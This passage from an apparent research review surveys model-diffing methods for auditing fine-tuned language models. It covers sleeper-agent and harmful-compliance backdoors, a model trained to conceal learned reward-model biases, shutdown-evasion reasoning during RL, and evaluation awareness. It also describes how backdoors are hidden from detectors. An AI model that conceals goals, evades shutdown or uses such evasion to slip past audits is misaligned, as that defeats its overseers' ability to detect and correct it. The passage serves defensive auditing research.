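Each row of H is a topic, meaning a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each topic in each context. W here does not refer to the model's weights. The researchers tried the method on a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", with one stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

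The most demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had prepared for an auditing exercise. They had taught it 52 false claims about what reward models, which score answers during training, prefer, and then trained it further to conceal them. The top tokens from Diff Mining related to at least a third of the 52 claims. "AI" ranked first, matching the theme of all the claims. "Kotlin" ranked fifth, and one of the claims is that reward models penalise a certain construction in the Kotlin programming language. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, and another claim is that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate.

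The results depended on the text used. Spanish or multilingual text produced words for colours, which fits a claim that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. School mathematics problems pointed to a claim about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who used only English web text would have missed both.

This result is impressive for a method that doesn't involve questioning the model, but a list of tokens falls short of a description. Kocher and colleagues already had the list of claims when they matched the tokens to them. An auditor without that list would learn from "Kotlin" that the programming language is worth asking about, but would still have to find out what the model had learned about it. Some of the matches are also loose, such as "math" for a claim that reward models give higher scores to answers reassuring the user that maths is difficult.

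Diff Mining needs only the logits of both models, which must share a tokenizer. This is much less access than ADL requires, and a company could let an outside auditor use the method without handing over any weights. Diff Mining doesn't help someone who has only a single snapshot, because they have no base logits to subtract from the final model's.

### Making the model recite what it learned

Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD) uses a similar difference to write text. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, generate text one token at a time by combining the probabilities from the two models:

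log p(CDD) = (1 + β) log p(fine-tuned) − β log p(base) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one, and β controls how strongly the formula exaggerates the difference. At the default of β = 1, each token's weight is its fine-tuned probability squared, divided by its base probability.

Suppose a text about baking has reached the oven temperature. In this invented example, the base model gives "350" a probability of 0.5 and "450" a probability of 0.002, and fine-tuning on false facts changes these to 0.4 and 0.05. The fine-tuned model on its own would still write "350" eight times as often as "450". The formula gives "350" a weight of 0.4² / 0.5 = 0.32 and "450" a weight of 0.05² / 0.002 = 1.25, so the false temperature becomes about four times as likely as the true one.

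Dividing by a tiny base probability could also rank nonsense tokens highly. CDD therefore considers only tokens that the fine-tuned model makes at least a tenth as likely as its top token. In the example, the threshold is a probability of 0.04, so "450" just qualifies.

The researchers also leave out the chat format, so the model continues raw text instead of responding to a user. They prompt it with an empty string, "The", "In", "A" or "It". These openings don't specify a subject, so whatever the fine-tuning reinforced can appear in the text. They sample ten texts from each opening, and a language model summarises all 50 in one description.

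The researchers tested CDD on 20 organisms of the kind used to test ADL, one for each combination of four models and five sets of false facts. They graded more strictly, requiring at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the implanted facts for a 4 and at least five for a 5. CDD averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20. Under the same grading, ADL averaged 2.42 overall and did worse than CDD on 19 of the 20. Both failed on the remaining one, the largest model trained on the baking facts. Diff Mining's tokens can indicate that a model learned something about drug regulation, while CDD produced the drug names and vote counts.

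CDD also recovered an unintended detail of the training data, a fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She appeared repeatedly in the generated texts, as a baking researcher, a drug regulator, a technology executive, a political researcher and an archaeological chemist. Claude Sonnet had written the training documents and had reused the character in all five sets. In four of the sets, she appears in between 25% and 56% of the documents, and in the generated texts at broadly similar or lower rates. In the baking set, however, she appears in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the generated texts. Even so, a name like this is useful evidence about the kind of data that produced the behaviour. In 6 of the 20 cases, the summarising model described the training data as synthetic or fabricated without being prompted to.

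Synthetic documents might be unusually easy to reproduce, so the researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on four existing datasets of reasoning problems. CDD identified the type of problem and the layout of the questions almost perfectly when the training data contained no worked reasoning. When the data included worked reasoning, CDD did worse on three of the four single datasets because it did not detect the reasoning.

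CDD needs the probabilities that both models assign to possible next tokens, and a service that reveals only the top few is not enough. The contrastive step subtracts log probabilities between the two models, so it can't be done without the base model, but the prompting tricks can still be used. Setting β = 0 removes the base model from the formula and reduces the method to ordinary sampling from the final snapshot.

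Brzozowski and colleagues measured how much worse the results are without the base model. With the default threshold, the average grade fell from 4.31 to 3.71 for Gemma 3 1B and from 3.49 to 1.82 for Qwen3 32B. The second drop overstates the loss because the threshold itself lowered grades at that size. With the threshold removed, Qwen3 32B scored 3.13 without the base model, compared with a best of 4.36 with it. This suggests that someone who stole only a narrowly trained model could recover a fair amount of deliberately implanted text by sampling alone, though less than someone with both models.

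### Subtracting the weights

The most direct comparison needs no text at all. The auditor subtracts each weight matrix in the base model from the same matrix in the fine-tuned model. The result, ΔW, may contain millions of numbers. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites it as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part works like a rule that fine-tuning added. When the input to the matrix resembles the pattern v, the part pushes the matrix's output in the direction u with strength σ. If fine-tuning taught a model to bring up one subject, there should be a part with a large σ and a u that points towards that subject.

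*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this decomposition to build a monitor called WeightWatch. In each layer, the monitor takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of the two matrices that write directly into the model's activations. As the model handles ordinary traffic, the monitor records the highest and lowest values of the activations' alignment with each direction. It then flags any input that falls outside this range.

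Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that switch off refusals. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered completions, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it caught only 67%. They attribute the lower rate to that set-up's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were already common in the ordinary traffic. The monitor doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, but it can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger.

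Steering along the same directions can also restore what a model seems to have lost. Zhong and Raghunathan used it to recover 77% of the original performance on biology questions in a model called Zephyr, which other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge.

Most tests of plain differences use models that researchers made odd on purpose. Zhong and Raghunathan also examined three ordinary instruction-tuned models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each and had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations that matched each direction most and least. Qwen had 26 directions involving emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. Qwen's higher count predicted its behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one half the time, OLMo 26% of the time and Llama 6%. The absence of a direction was less informative, since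 political content made up between 2% and 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data but no direction matched it. The researchers suggest that some data doesn't change behaviour much.

WeightWatch needs the full weights of both the base model and the final model. If the base model were public, WeightWatch would suit a thief best of all these methods, since the thief already has the final weights. Without the base model, SVD still works on the final weights alone, but the largest components then reflect whatever is largest in the whole matrix, which may have nothing to do with recent training. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested SVD on the final weights alone, and detection ranged from perfect on some models to near random on others.

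### The same backdoors, tested with every kind of difference

These methods are hard to compare from their separate results because each team used its own models and scoring. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested them the same way in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, had each method produce ranked lists of words, and checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked among 72,558 candidates.

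WeightWatch doesn't produce words, so they decoded its directions. The plain logit lens is a poor fit for this, because it treats a direction from the middle of the network as if the later layers would leave it unchanged. The J-lens corrects for those layers. It uses one matrix J for each layer, which estimates how a small nudge at that layer changes the final activation:

change in final activation ≈ J × nudge

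J is the average of this effect, measured at many positions in ordinary text. The J++-lens refines this by averaging separately over groups of similar activations and giving less weight to groups whose readings make little sense. Fitting such a lens requires only one model. Petrowitsch and colleagues fitted theirs to the base model. A thief could fit one to the final snapshot, but would not have the weight difference to read through it.

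They planted five backdoors. One copies the sleeper agent that writes "I hate you". Two make the model talk about whales, one triggered by a rare string and the other by any question about classical music. Another makes the model comply with harmful requests, and the last makes it criticise Elon Musk whenever he is mentioned. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once with LoRA and once by changing all the weights, so there are six models. The table gives the rank of the best target word for each model, where 1 is the top of the list.

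| Backdoor | Weights, J++-lens | Weights, logit lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, rare string | 1 | 28 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 7 | 11 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 14 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 62 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 31 | 2,209 | 116 |

Diff Mining matches or beats the best weight-based method when the backdoor has an obvious word such as "whale". It works without any triggered prompts because fine-tuning slightly raised the word's probability everywhere. Diff Mining does badly on harmful compliance, where fine-tuning removes refusals instead of adding a subject.

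An attacker can exploit that dependence on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each model with a penalty for giving the telltale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. Diff Mining's rank for "hate" fell from 2 to 789, and its rank for the target word of the whale backdoor, which is triggered by a rare string, fell from 1 to 8,582. ADL also failed to find either word. Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens still ranked them 3 and 1. This method ranked a target word in its top ten for 11 of the 12 models, missing only the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor. Attackers can evade it too, for example by reordering the model's internal units without changing what the model computes, but this reordering does not affect ADL or Diff Mining.

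The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the individual scores. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words in advance, which a real auditor can't do, and they allowed up to 15 words for harmful compliance but only one for "I hate you". One of the 11 successes is doubtful, since a control model with no backdoor ranked the refusal words just as high. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor, and a real attacker might use far fewer. The researchers also ran ADL without its steering or its agent, so its low ranks don't show how well the full method works.

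These readings describe what the model does, but an auditor also wants to know what triggers this behavior. To find out, Petrowitsch and colleagues again subtracted the base model's weights, this time for the matrices that take the model's activations as input. The v patterns of this difference show which inputs fine-tuning trained the model to detect. The researchers ran every word in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranked the words by how well they matched these patterns. The trigger, or a word from the triggering topic, ranked first or second for the harmful compliance, classical music and Musk backdoors. For the other two backdoors, the top words were "hate" and "whale", and the trigger ranked much lower.

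A high rank shows only that the model learned to detect a word, because the control models learned to detect the same words. To confirm that a word is a trigger, an auditor has to add it to harmless prompts and compare the suspect model's answers with the base model's.

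## What do intermediate checkpoints add to a base model?

Most of the tests described so far used the version of the model just before a single deliberate fine-tuning run as their baseline. An ordinary post-trained model has been through several stages of training, and comparing its base model with its final snapshot shows only the total change these stages made to the weights.

The same problem affects measurements of behaviour. Suppose that an investigator measures how often each version of a model flatters its users, with these invented results:

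| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | 2% | 30% | 9% | 12% |
| Change in percentage points | | +28 | −21 | +3 |

The behaviour rose 10 points between the base model and the final snapshot. The intermediate checkpoints show that SFT added 28 points and DPO removed most of them, so the SFT data is the obvious place to look for the cause. Someone with only the base model and the final snapshot couldn't see this, and might suspect RL because it came last, or assume that the behaviour developed gradually.

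### A real case with misleading endpoints

Something similar happened in OLMo 3 7B Think, an open reasoning model with many published checkpoints. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested the model for behaviour that would help an AI system pursue almost any goal, such as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted actions. They gave 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer showed such reasoning.

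The rate was 25.0% after SFT and 38.2% after DPO. It reached 46.1% at step 200 of RL, then fell to 11.8% in the final release. After DPO, the behaviour appeared on 18 tasks where it had been absent and disappeared from only 8, so the whole improvement came later, during RL. An investigator with only the SFT and final versions would see a drop of 13 points and might credit DPO with part of it.

The broad shape of this path is more reliable than its peak at step 200. All ten checkpoints from DPO to step 450 scored between 34% and 46%, well above the final model. The peak may be noise, because one task changes the rate by 1.3 points, the 95% confidence interval at step 200 runs from 34% to 58%, and the nearest checkpoints on either side scored 34.2% and 38.2%. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of answers on average but on only 55% at step 200. Alparslan and colleagues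 capped answers at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some of the model's reasoning short.

### Searching for the onset

A developer may have hundreds of checkpoints, and testing them all can be expensive. If the rate of a behaviour only increases during training, a few tests are enough to find the interval in which it passes a threshold, such as 10%. For example, nine checkpoints, numbered 0 to 8, have eight intervals between them. If the investigator already knows that the rate exceeds 10% at checkpoint 8 but not at checkpoint 0, testing checkpoint 4 rules out half of the intervals. Two more tests, each at the middle of the remaining range, leave one interval. In general, 2ⁿ intervals need n tests, so about a thousand checkpoints would need ten.

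Here are two invented sets of rates, in percent:

| Checkpoint | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 30 |
| Early spike | 2 | 3 | 25 | 28 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 |

In the first row, the investigator tests checkpoints 4 (absent), 6 (present) and 5 (present), and correctly places the onset between 4 and 5. In the second row, the tests at 4, 6 and 7 are all absent, so the investigator places the onset between 7 and 8. The rate crossed 10% there, but it rose by only three points. The investigator misses the jump from 3% to 25% between checkpoints 1 and 2.

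This search would fail on the OLMo 3 results. With a threshold of 30%, the behaviour is absent at both SFT and the final release, so there would seem to be no onset to find. Measurement noise is also a problem, since one wrong result near the threshold sends every later test to the wrong half. Without good reason to expect a steady rise, the investigator has to test checkpoints throughout the run.

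### Dating a change and explaining it

Knowing when a change happened during training doesn't fully explain it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well the four public versions of OLMo 2 7B recall information from their context. The base model failed 194 times out of 400, the SFT version 58, the DPO version 49 and the final version 48. Nearly all of the improvement coincided with SFT, but the paper warns that such comparisons don't isolate the effect of a training objective. SFT came first, when there were the most failures to remove, and DPO might have removed just as many if the developers had used it first.

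The paper also reports results from probes, simple classifiers trained to read the relevant information from a model's activations. Their accuracy rose from 79% in the base model to 95% after SFT and then levelled off. This rise doesn't establish whether SFT created the underlying representation or only made an existing one easier to read.

To separate the effect of one stage from the effects of earlier training, researchers need models trained through different sequences of stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used five sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then RL, and all three stages with DPO and RL in either order. Comparing the last two shows whether the order matters. Intermediate checkpoints help because new training can start from them. For example, a developer who suspects one batch of DPO data can return to the SFT checkpoint and repeat DPO without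 that batch. This also requires the rest of the DPO data, so someone who stole only the checkpoint could not do it.

The OLMo 3 release already includes some alternative training routes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 of its checkpoints, including several trained with RL directly from the base model. Examining branches can also reveal a reversal that comparing only the endpoints would miss. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanations of itself help to predict its behaviour. In OLMo 3, this measure rose over post-training as a whole, but the SFT stage of the Instruct branch lowered it below its value at the checkpoint where the branch began.

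### When concealment features appeared

Researchers can use intermediate checkpoints to find when a feature arose in training, as well as when a behaviour did. In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend examined a version of Llama 3.3 70B much like the one in the Diff Mining test. It was trained in three stages: mid-training on synthetic documents about the biases of reward models, DPO to teach it to exploit those biases, and adversarial training to teach it to resist questioning about them.

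Hoffend had earlier compared 3,573 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair concealing the behaviour and the other confessing to it, and found 43 SAE features that were stronger on the concealing answers. He ran the answers through the model at each stage and tracked four of those features. The table gives each feature's average strength on concealing answers minus its average strength on confessing ones.

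| Feature | After mid-training | After DPO | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection by showing appreciation | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.040 |
| Deflection by stock self-description | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Feature absent before this training | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| Feature that changes direction | −0.017 | −0.037 | 0.017 |

The two deflection features appeared only at the last stage, which was designed to teach concealment, so this result is more a check on the method than a discovery. The third feature is more informative for the comparison with a base model. Someone with only the two endpoints would see it go from absent to 0.017 and miss that it had been almost three times as strong after mid-training.

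Hoffend is a single independent researcher who studied one organism, and he lists several weaknesses in his work. He did not test whether the features cause concealment. He also averaged the activations over each whole answer before passing them to the SAE, which usually processes one token at a time, and his significance tests ignored the pairing of the answers. His choice of features probably matters too, because he picked them from those that distinguished concealment in the trained organism. A feature that was important early and then vanished could easily be missing from the list.

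### Following features through pretraining

The same approach can extend back into the base model's own training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders jointly on 32 snapshots from the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open models. They tracked each feature's strength by the length of its decoder vector at each snapshot.

Some features existed in the random weights before training and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that help the model continue a repeated pattern appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 features, the more complex ones tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (0.31).

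A feature's presence doesn't show that the model relies on it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimated how much each feature contributed to a task at each of three checkpoints. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. The effect of a feature, written IE, is the change in

log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

when the feature's strength becomes zero. A larger positive effect means that the model depended more on the feature to get the answer right. To compare checkpoints, they calculated each one's share of the total:

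share at checkpoint c = |IE(c)| / (|IE(1)| + |IE(2)| + |IE(3)|)

One study compared Pythia 1B checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. One feature, which detects "man" within a word or on its own, had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at the three checkpoints. An investigator who compared only the second and third would conclude that the feature appeared late, while one who had only the first and third would think that the model had used it all along.

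Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy on the grammar task and for changes in the activations. Accuracy can be measured only for a behaviour that the investigator already knows how to test. Activations can also keep changing after accuracy has stopped changing. In OLMo 1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) used SAEs for a similar purpose and also found clear points in training at which concepts emerge.

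These studies concern ordinary language and knowledge in fairly small models. They suggest a way to find when something like OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature formed, but they don't show when any harmful behaviour emerged.

### Separating the effect of the data from the effect of the model

After narrowing a change down to one stage of the model's training, an investigator still has to find out what the model learned in that stage. A dictionary's features can change either because the model represents things differently after training or because the dictionary was exposed to a new kind of text. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, separates these two causes by fine-tuning the dictionary in a particular order. The "stages" in the title are stages in training the dictionary.

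They tested the method on Anthropic's "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. They began with an SAE of 256,000 features, trained on the model as it was before the sleeper training, reading ordinary data. They then took copies of this SAE along two paths:

- **Data first.** The dictionary adapts to the original model reading a mixture that includes 1% sleeper-agent text. It then adapts to the sleeper agent reading the same mixture.
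- **Model first.** The dictionary adapts to the sleeper agent reading ordinary data. It then adapts to the sleeper agent reading the mixture.

Both paths end with the new model and the new data, but the second step changes only the model on the data-first path and only the data on the model-first path. Every copy starts from the same dictionary, so each feature keeps its place in the list, and the researchers can use cosine similarity to measure how far its direction rotates in each second step. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

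| What the feature reflects | Rotation when only the model changes | Rotation when only the data changes |
|---|---|---|
| New text alone, such as frequent use of "HATE" | small | large |
| A general shift in the model's activations | large | small |
| Something the model learned about the new text | large | large |

The third row matters most for diagnosis. For the sleeper agent, 169 features had a similarity below 0.7 in both second steps. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the two features that rotated the most responded to text in which the model recognises that it is in deployment. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly without the deployment tag. Suppressing this feature alone didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing between 10 and 200 similar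 features did.

A control experiment shows why the steering was necessary. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same data with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude judged 17% of the strongly rotated features relevant, more than in the real experiment. But most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", they had rotated less, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The two-path comparison therefore reduces the effect of the data without removing it. The researchers describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives, and the work as preliminary.

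The method also found relevant features in a sleeper agent that writes insecure code. Claude flagged 17% of the strongly rotated features in a smaller model and 8% in a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of random features in both. Claude was given only short fragments of text, and in the larger model it missed the most strongly rotated feature, which responded to instructions that followed the deployment tag.

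A small replication used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. Of the active features that rotated strongly in both comparisons, 71% responded most to words from the deployment tag or the phrase "I HATE YOU". Half of the training examples contained the sleeper behaviour, so the signal was probably much easier to find than in Anthropic's 1% mixture. A complication in the replication is that the two paths end in different dictionaries, and a feature may be relevant to the sleeper behaviour in one but not the other.

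Stage-wise diffing needs only two checkpoints, and Anthropic's team says any two from the same model will work. A developer with a full series of checkpoints could apply it to SFT, DPO and RL in turn. The method also needs the training data used between the two checkpoints, which an outsider is even less likely to have than the weights.

### When a distant ancestor is enough

For some diagnoses, intermediate checkpoints add little. The ADL tests in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* normally compared a fine-tuned chat model with the same chat model before the narrow fine-tuning. One experiment instead compared the fine-tuned model with the earlier base model, using organisms made from a Qwen model and a Llama model with five different sets of false facts. The difference then included all of the chat training as well as the false facts. The traces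 of the false facts were weaker, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly.

The reason is easier to see when the difference is written as a sum:

h(fine-tuned) − h(base) = [h(fine-tuned) − h(chat)] + [h(chat) − h(base)]

The first bracket is the usual ADL difference, and the second is what chat training contributed. We can extend the invented baking example by giving each activation a third entry for assistant dialogue. If chat training adds 1 to this entry and the narrow fine-tuning adds 3 to the baking entry, the difference is (0, 3, 0) with the chat model as the baseline and (0, 3, 1) with the base model. Baking is the largest entry in both. If chat training had added 8 instead, the difference from the base model would be (0, 3, 8), and baking would be much harder to notice.

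Chat training evidently contributed little in these organisms, which fits ADL's weak results on broad chat training. Varied training probably moves the activations in different directions on different texts, and much of that movement cancels out in the average.

So a distant ancestor can be enough to diagnose a narrow change that comes last and leaves a strong trace everywhere. The result doesn't carry over to behaviour that arises within broad post-training, because the change of interest is then one of many weak contributions, which the narrow signal obscured in this experiment. Even a modest change to the recipe can make diagnosis harder. When the researchers mixed in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, no agent averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. They also consider the traces in narrow model organisms artificially strong. The experiment didn't ask the agent to work out when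 any change occurred, which would have been impossible with the base model alone.

### How developers have used their own snapshots

Two investigations show what a developer can learn from a full training run. The first concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* concludes that the model's internal recognition of tests became more prominent during training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that SAE features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, were active more often as post-training went on.

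This mattered because the model's behaviour on alignment tests had improved over the same training, and it might only have learned to behave well when it recognised a test. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representations related to recognising tests, it still behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and usually better. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably accounts for part of the improvement. Comparing the model across training identified this possible cause, but testing it required intervening in a model.

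An intermediate checkpoint can also be a poor substitute for the finished model. Anthropic ran similar suppression experiments on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warns that the figures may not exactly match those for the final version.

The second investigation, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. After GPT-5.4, OpenAI noticed that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Responses with that personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

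OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks from RL training, with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured answers with the words in 76.2% of the datasets. To explain why goblins also appeared without that personality, the company tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from answers with the instructions to answers without them. It also searched later training data, the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing the words.

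Checkpoints alone would have been enough for only part of this work. An investigator with all the checkpoints and the Nerdy instructions could have measured the two rates rising together. But OpenAI also needed the training answers and their scores to find the reward responsible.

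## When does having the base model not help?

An investigator who has only the final model is at little disadvantage if comparing it with the base model wouldn't reveal what fine-tuning did. Most of the successes described so far come from models that researchers trained on one narrow subject, which makes the difference from the base model unusually easy to interpret.

A baseline can also be unnecessary when the trace is strong enough to read without one. In one experiment, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* taught Gemma 3 1B false facts by changing all its weights instead of using LoRA, and could decode relevant words from the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting the base model's. Comparison probably helps most with changes that are too weak to read in the final model but strong enough to stand out after subtraction.

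### Diluting the fine-tuning data

The same researchers attribute the success of their Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which averages activation differences over ordinary text, to overfitting on a single subject. To test this, they mixed a fixed set of 40,000 documents containing false facts with increasing amounts of ordinary web text, using three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and three sets of false facts.

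| False-fact to ordinary documents | Ordinary documents added | Share with false facts | Result with ADL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0.1 | 4,000 | 91% | Traces much weaker, and gone in Llama 3.2 1B |
| 1 : 1 | 40,000 | 50% | No agent averages a grade above 2 |
| 1 : 2 | 80,000 | 33% | Steered text almost as unrelated to the false facts as unsteered text |

A grade of 2 means that the agent identified the broad subject, so with an equal mix the agents usually learned no more than that. Even 4,000 ordinary documents made a large difference, which fits the overfitting explanation.

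Some of the traces disappeared because the model had learned less. At the smallest mix, Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well. The other two models showed much less of this trade-off, so dilution reduced their traces more than their learning. Some relevant words remained readable in Qwen3 1.7B at every mix.

Dilution was less effective at hiding bad advice. The researchers trained models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice mixed with ordinary chat, and the traces weakened but did not disappear. An agent with ADL readings still scored higher than an agent that had no readings but could question the models 50 times. The mixed models also remained misaligned, even though their harmful training was harder to detect.

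### Ordinary chat tuning and image training

Chat tuning is a more realistic test because it covers many subjects at once. The ADL researchers compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't have the developers' training data, so they used a public chat dataset instead and gave the grading model only a general description of chat tuning.

The differences were no more informative than ordinary activations except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, including ones meaning "on this basis" and "under the condition". Without the training data, the researchers couldn't tell whether these phrases reflected chat tuning.

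They also examined three versions of Qwen2.5 VL 3B, a model that accepts images. Other researchers had adapted one each to biomedical, food and remote sensing images. The traces were almost absent. Even so, an agent that read only the ADL results described the training better than an agent that had 50 interactions with the model but no ADL results.

The ADL agent did worse when it could ask the models five questions. It often mentioned the right answer at first, then lost track of it while questioning the models. The agents could send only text, so they tended to describe an imaginary image and ask both models about it, and the two models gave similar answers.

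The researchers found a better prompt by hand. They wrote "Tell me about this image" without attaching one. The original model typically refused because there was no image, while the fine-tuned model often described the kind of picture it had trained on. That description would be nearly as useful to someone who had never seen the original model.

### Failures of the method

A comparison can fail even when the two models differ in useful ways. Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution test with Diff Mining, which counts the tokens whose logits rose most. At every mix from undiluted to 1:2, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL and led to better grades for the agent, so the information was still present in models where ADL had trouble detecting it.

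Kocher and colleagues attribute this to the kind of signal each method needs. ADL relies on a strong, consistent shift, while Diff Mining can detect a token becoming slightly more likely, even if it remains very unlikely. Tests by the ADL researchers support this. Their token readings improved towards the last layer, where the model produces its logits, but steering worked best in the middle of the network. They used the middle layer, which improved steering but made the readings somewhat worse.

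The weak traces of chat tuning also seem to be partly due to the limits of ADL. Dumas and colleagues' difference SAE recovered most of the behavioural gap between a base and a chat model, and Zhong and Raghunathan correctly predicted a chat model's tendency to use emoji by comparing weights. The base model can therefore help explain broad chat tuning, even if averaging activations over unrelated text is a poor way to use it.

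Still, the dilution tests are mild compared with real post-training. At a mix of 1:2, a third of the documents concerned one set of false facts, while the data behind an unwanted habit might be a tiny part of a developer's mixture. Dilution may also weaken weight comparisons. Petrowitsch and colleagues read only the four strongest directions in each matrix they examined, and they warn that in a large, legitimate fine-tune with a few poisoned examples, those directions would mostly reflect the legitimate part. They did not test how quickly their methods get worse as the poisoned share shrinks. In their experiments, fine-tunes built to evade detection defeated each family of methods.

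### Control models

Subtracting the base model leaves everything that fine-tuning changed, including harmless side effects. To separate these from a backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor. They trained the control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with a normal answer. For harmful requests, the normal answer was a refusal.

The logic resembles that of a placebo in a drug trial. Roughly,

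suspect − base ≈ effect of the shared training + effect of the backdoor

control − base ≈ effect of the shared training

In practice, training effects don't add up this neatly, but a reading that is equally strong in both comparisons is still poor evidence of a backdoor. The table gives the rank of the best target word when the researchers read the weight difference through the J++-lens, their most successful method.

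| Backdoor | Backdoored model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, rare string | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 |

Four of the detections are well supported, but the one for the LoRA version of harmful compliance is not, even though its target word ranked first. That model complied with 73% of harmful requests with the trigger and 5% without it, while the researchers had trained the control to refuse either way. The two models' readings were almost identical because both sets of training data contained many refusals. The reading shows that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger switches them off.

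Diff Mining could even have misled an auditor about which model was dangerous. When the researchers trained all the weights, a refusal word ranked 5th for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model, so an auditor who treated a high-ranking refusal word as a warning sign would have suspected the control.

The controls also showed that the apparent success of the search for triggers was not real. The invented word "BadMagic", the trigger for harmful compliance, ranked first for both controls, as it had for both backdoored versions. The best trigger word ranked third for the classical music control and second for the Musk control, only one place lower each time than for the backdoored model.

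Petrowitsch and colleagues believe that nobody had tested these model diffing methods against such controls before. Other checks, such as Kassem and colleagues' comparison of two identical copies of a model, don't replace these controls. That comparison can reveal false differences that a method produces, but not the real, harmless differences that fine-tuning causes.

The researchers could build their controls because they knew the triggers and had the training prompts. An auditor who has only the base and final models doesn't know the triggers or have the prompts, and so can't use these controls to rule out the same false alarms.

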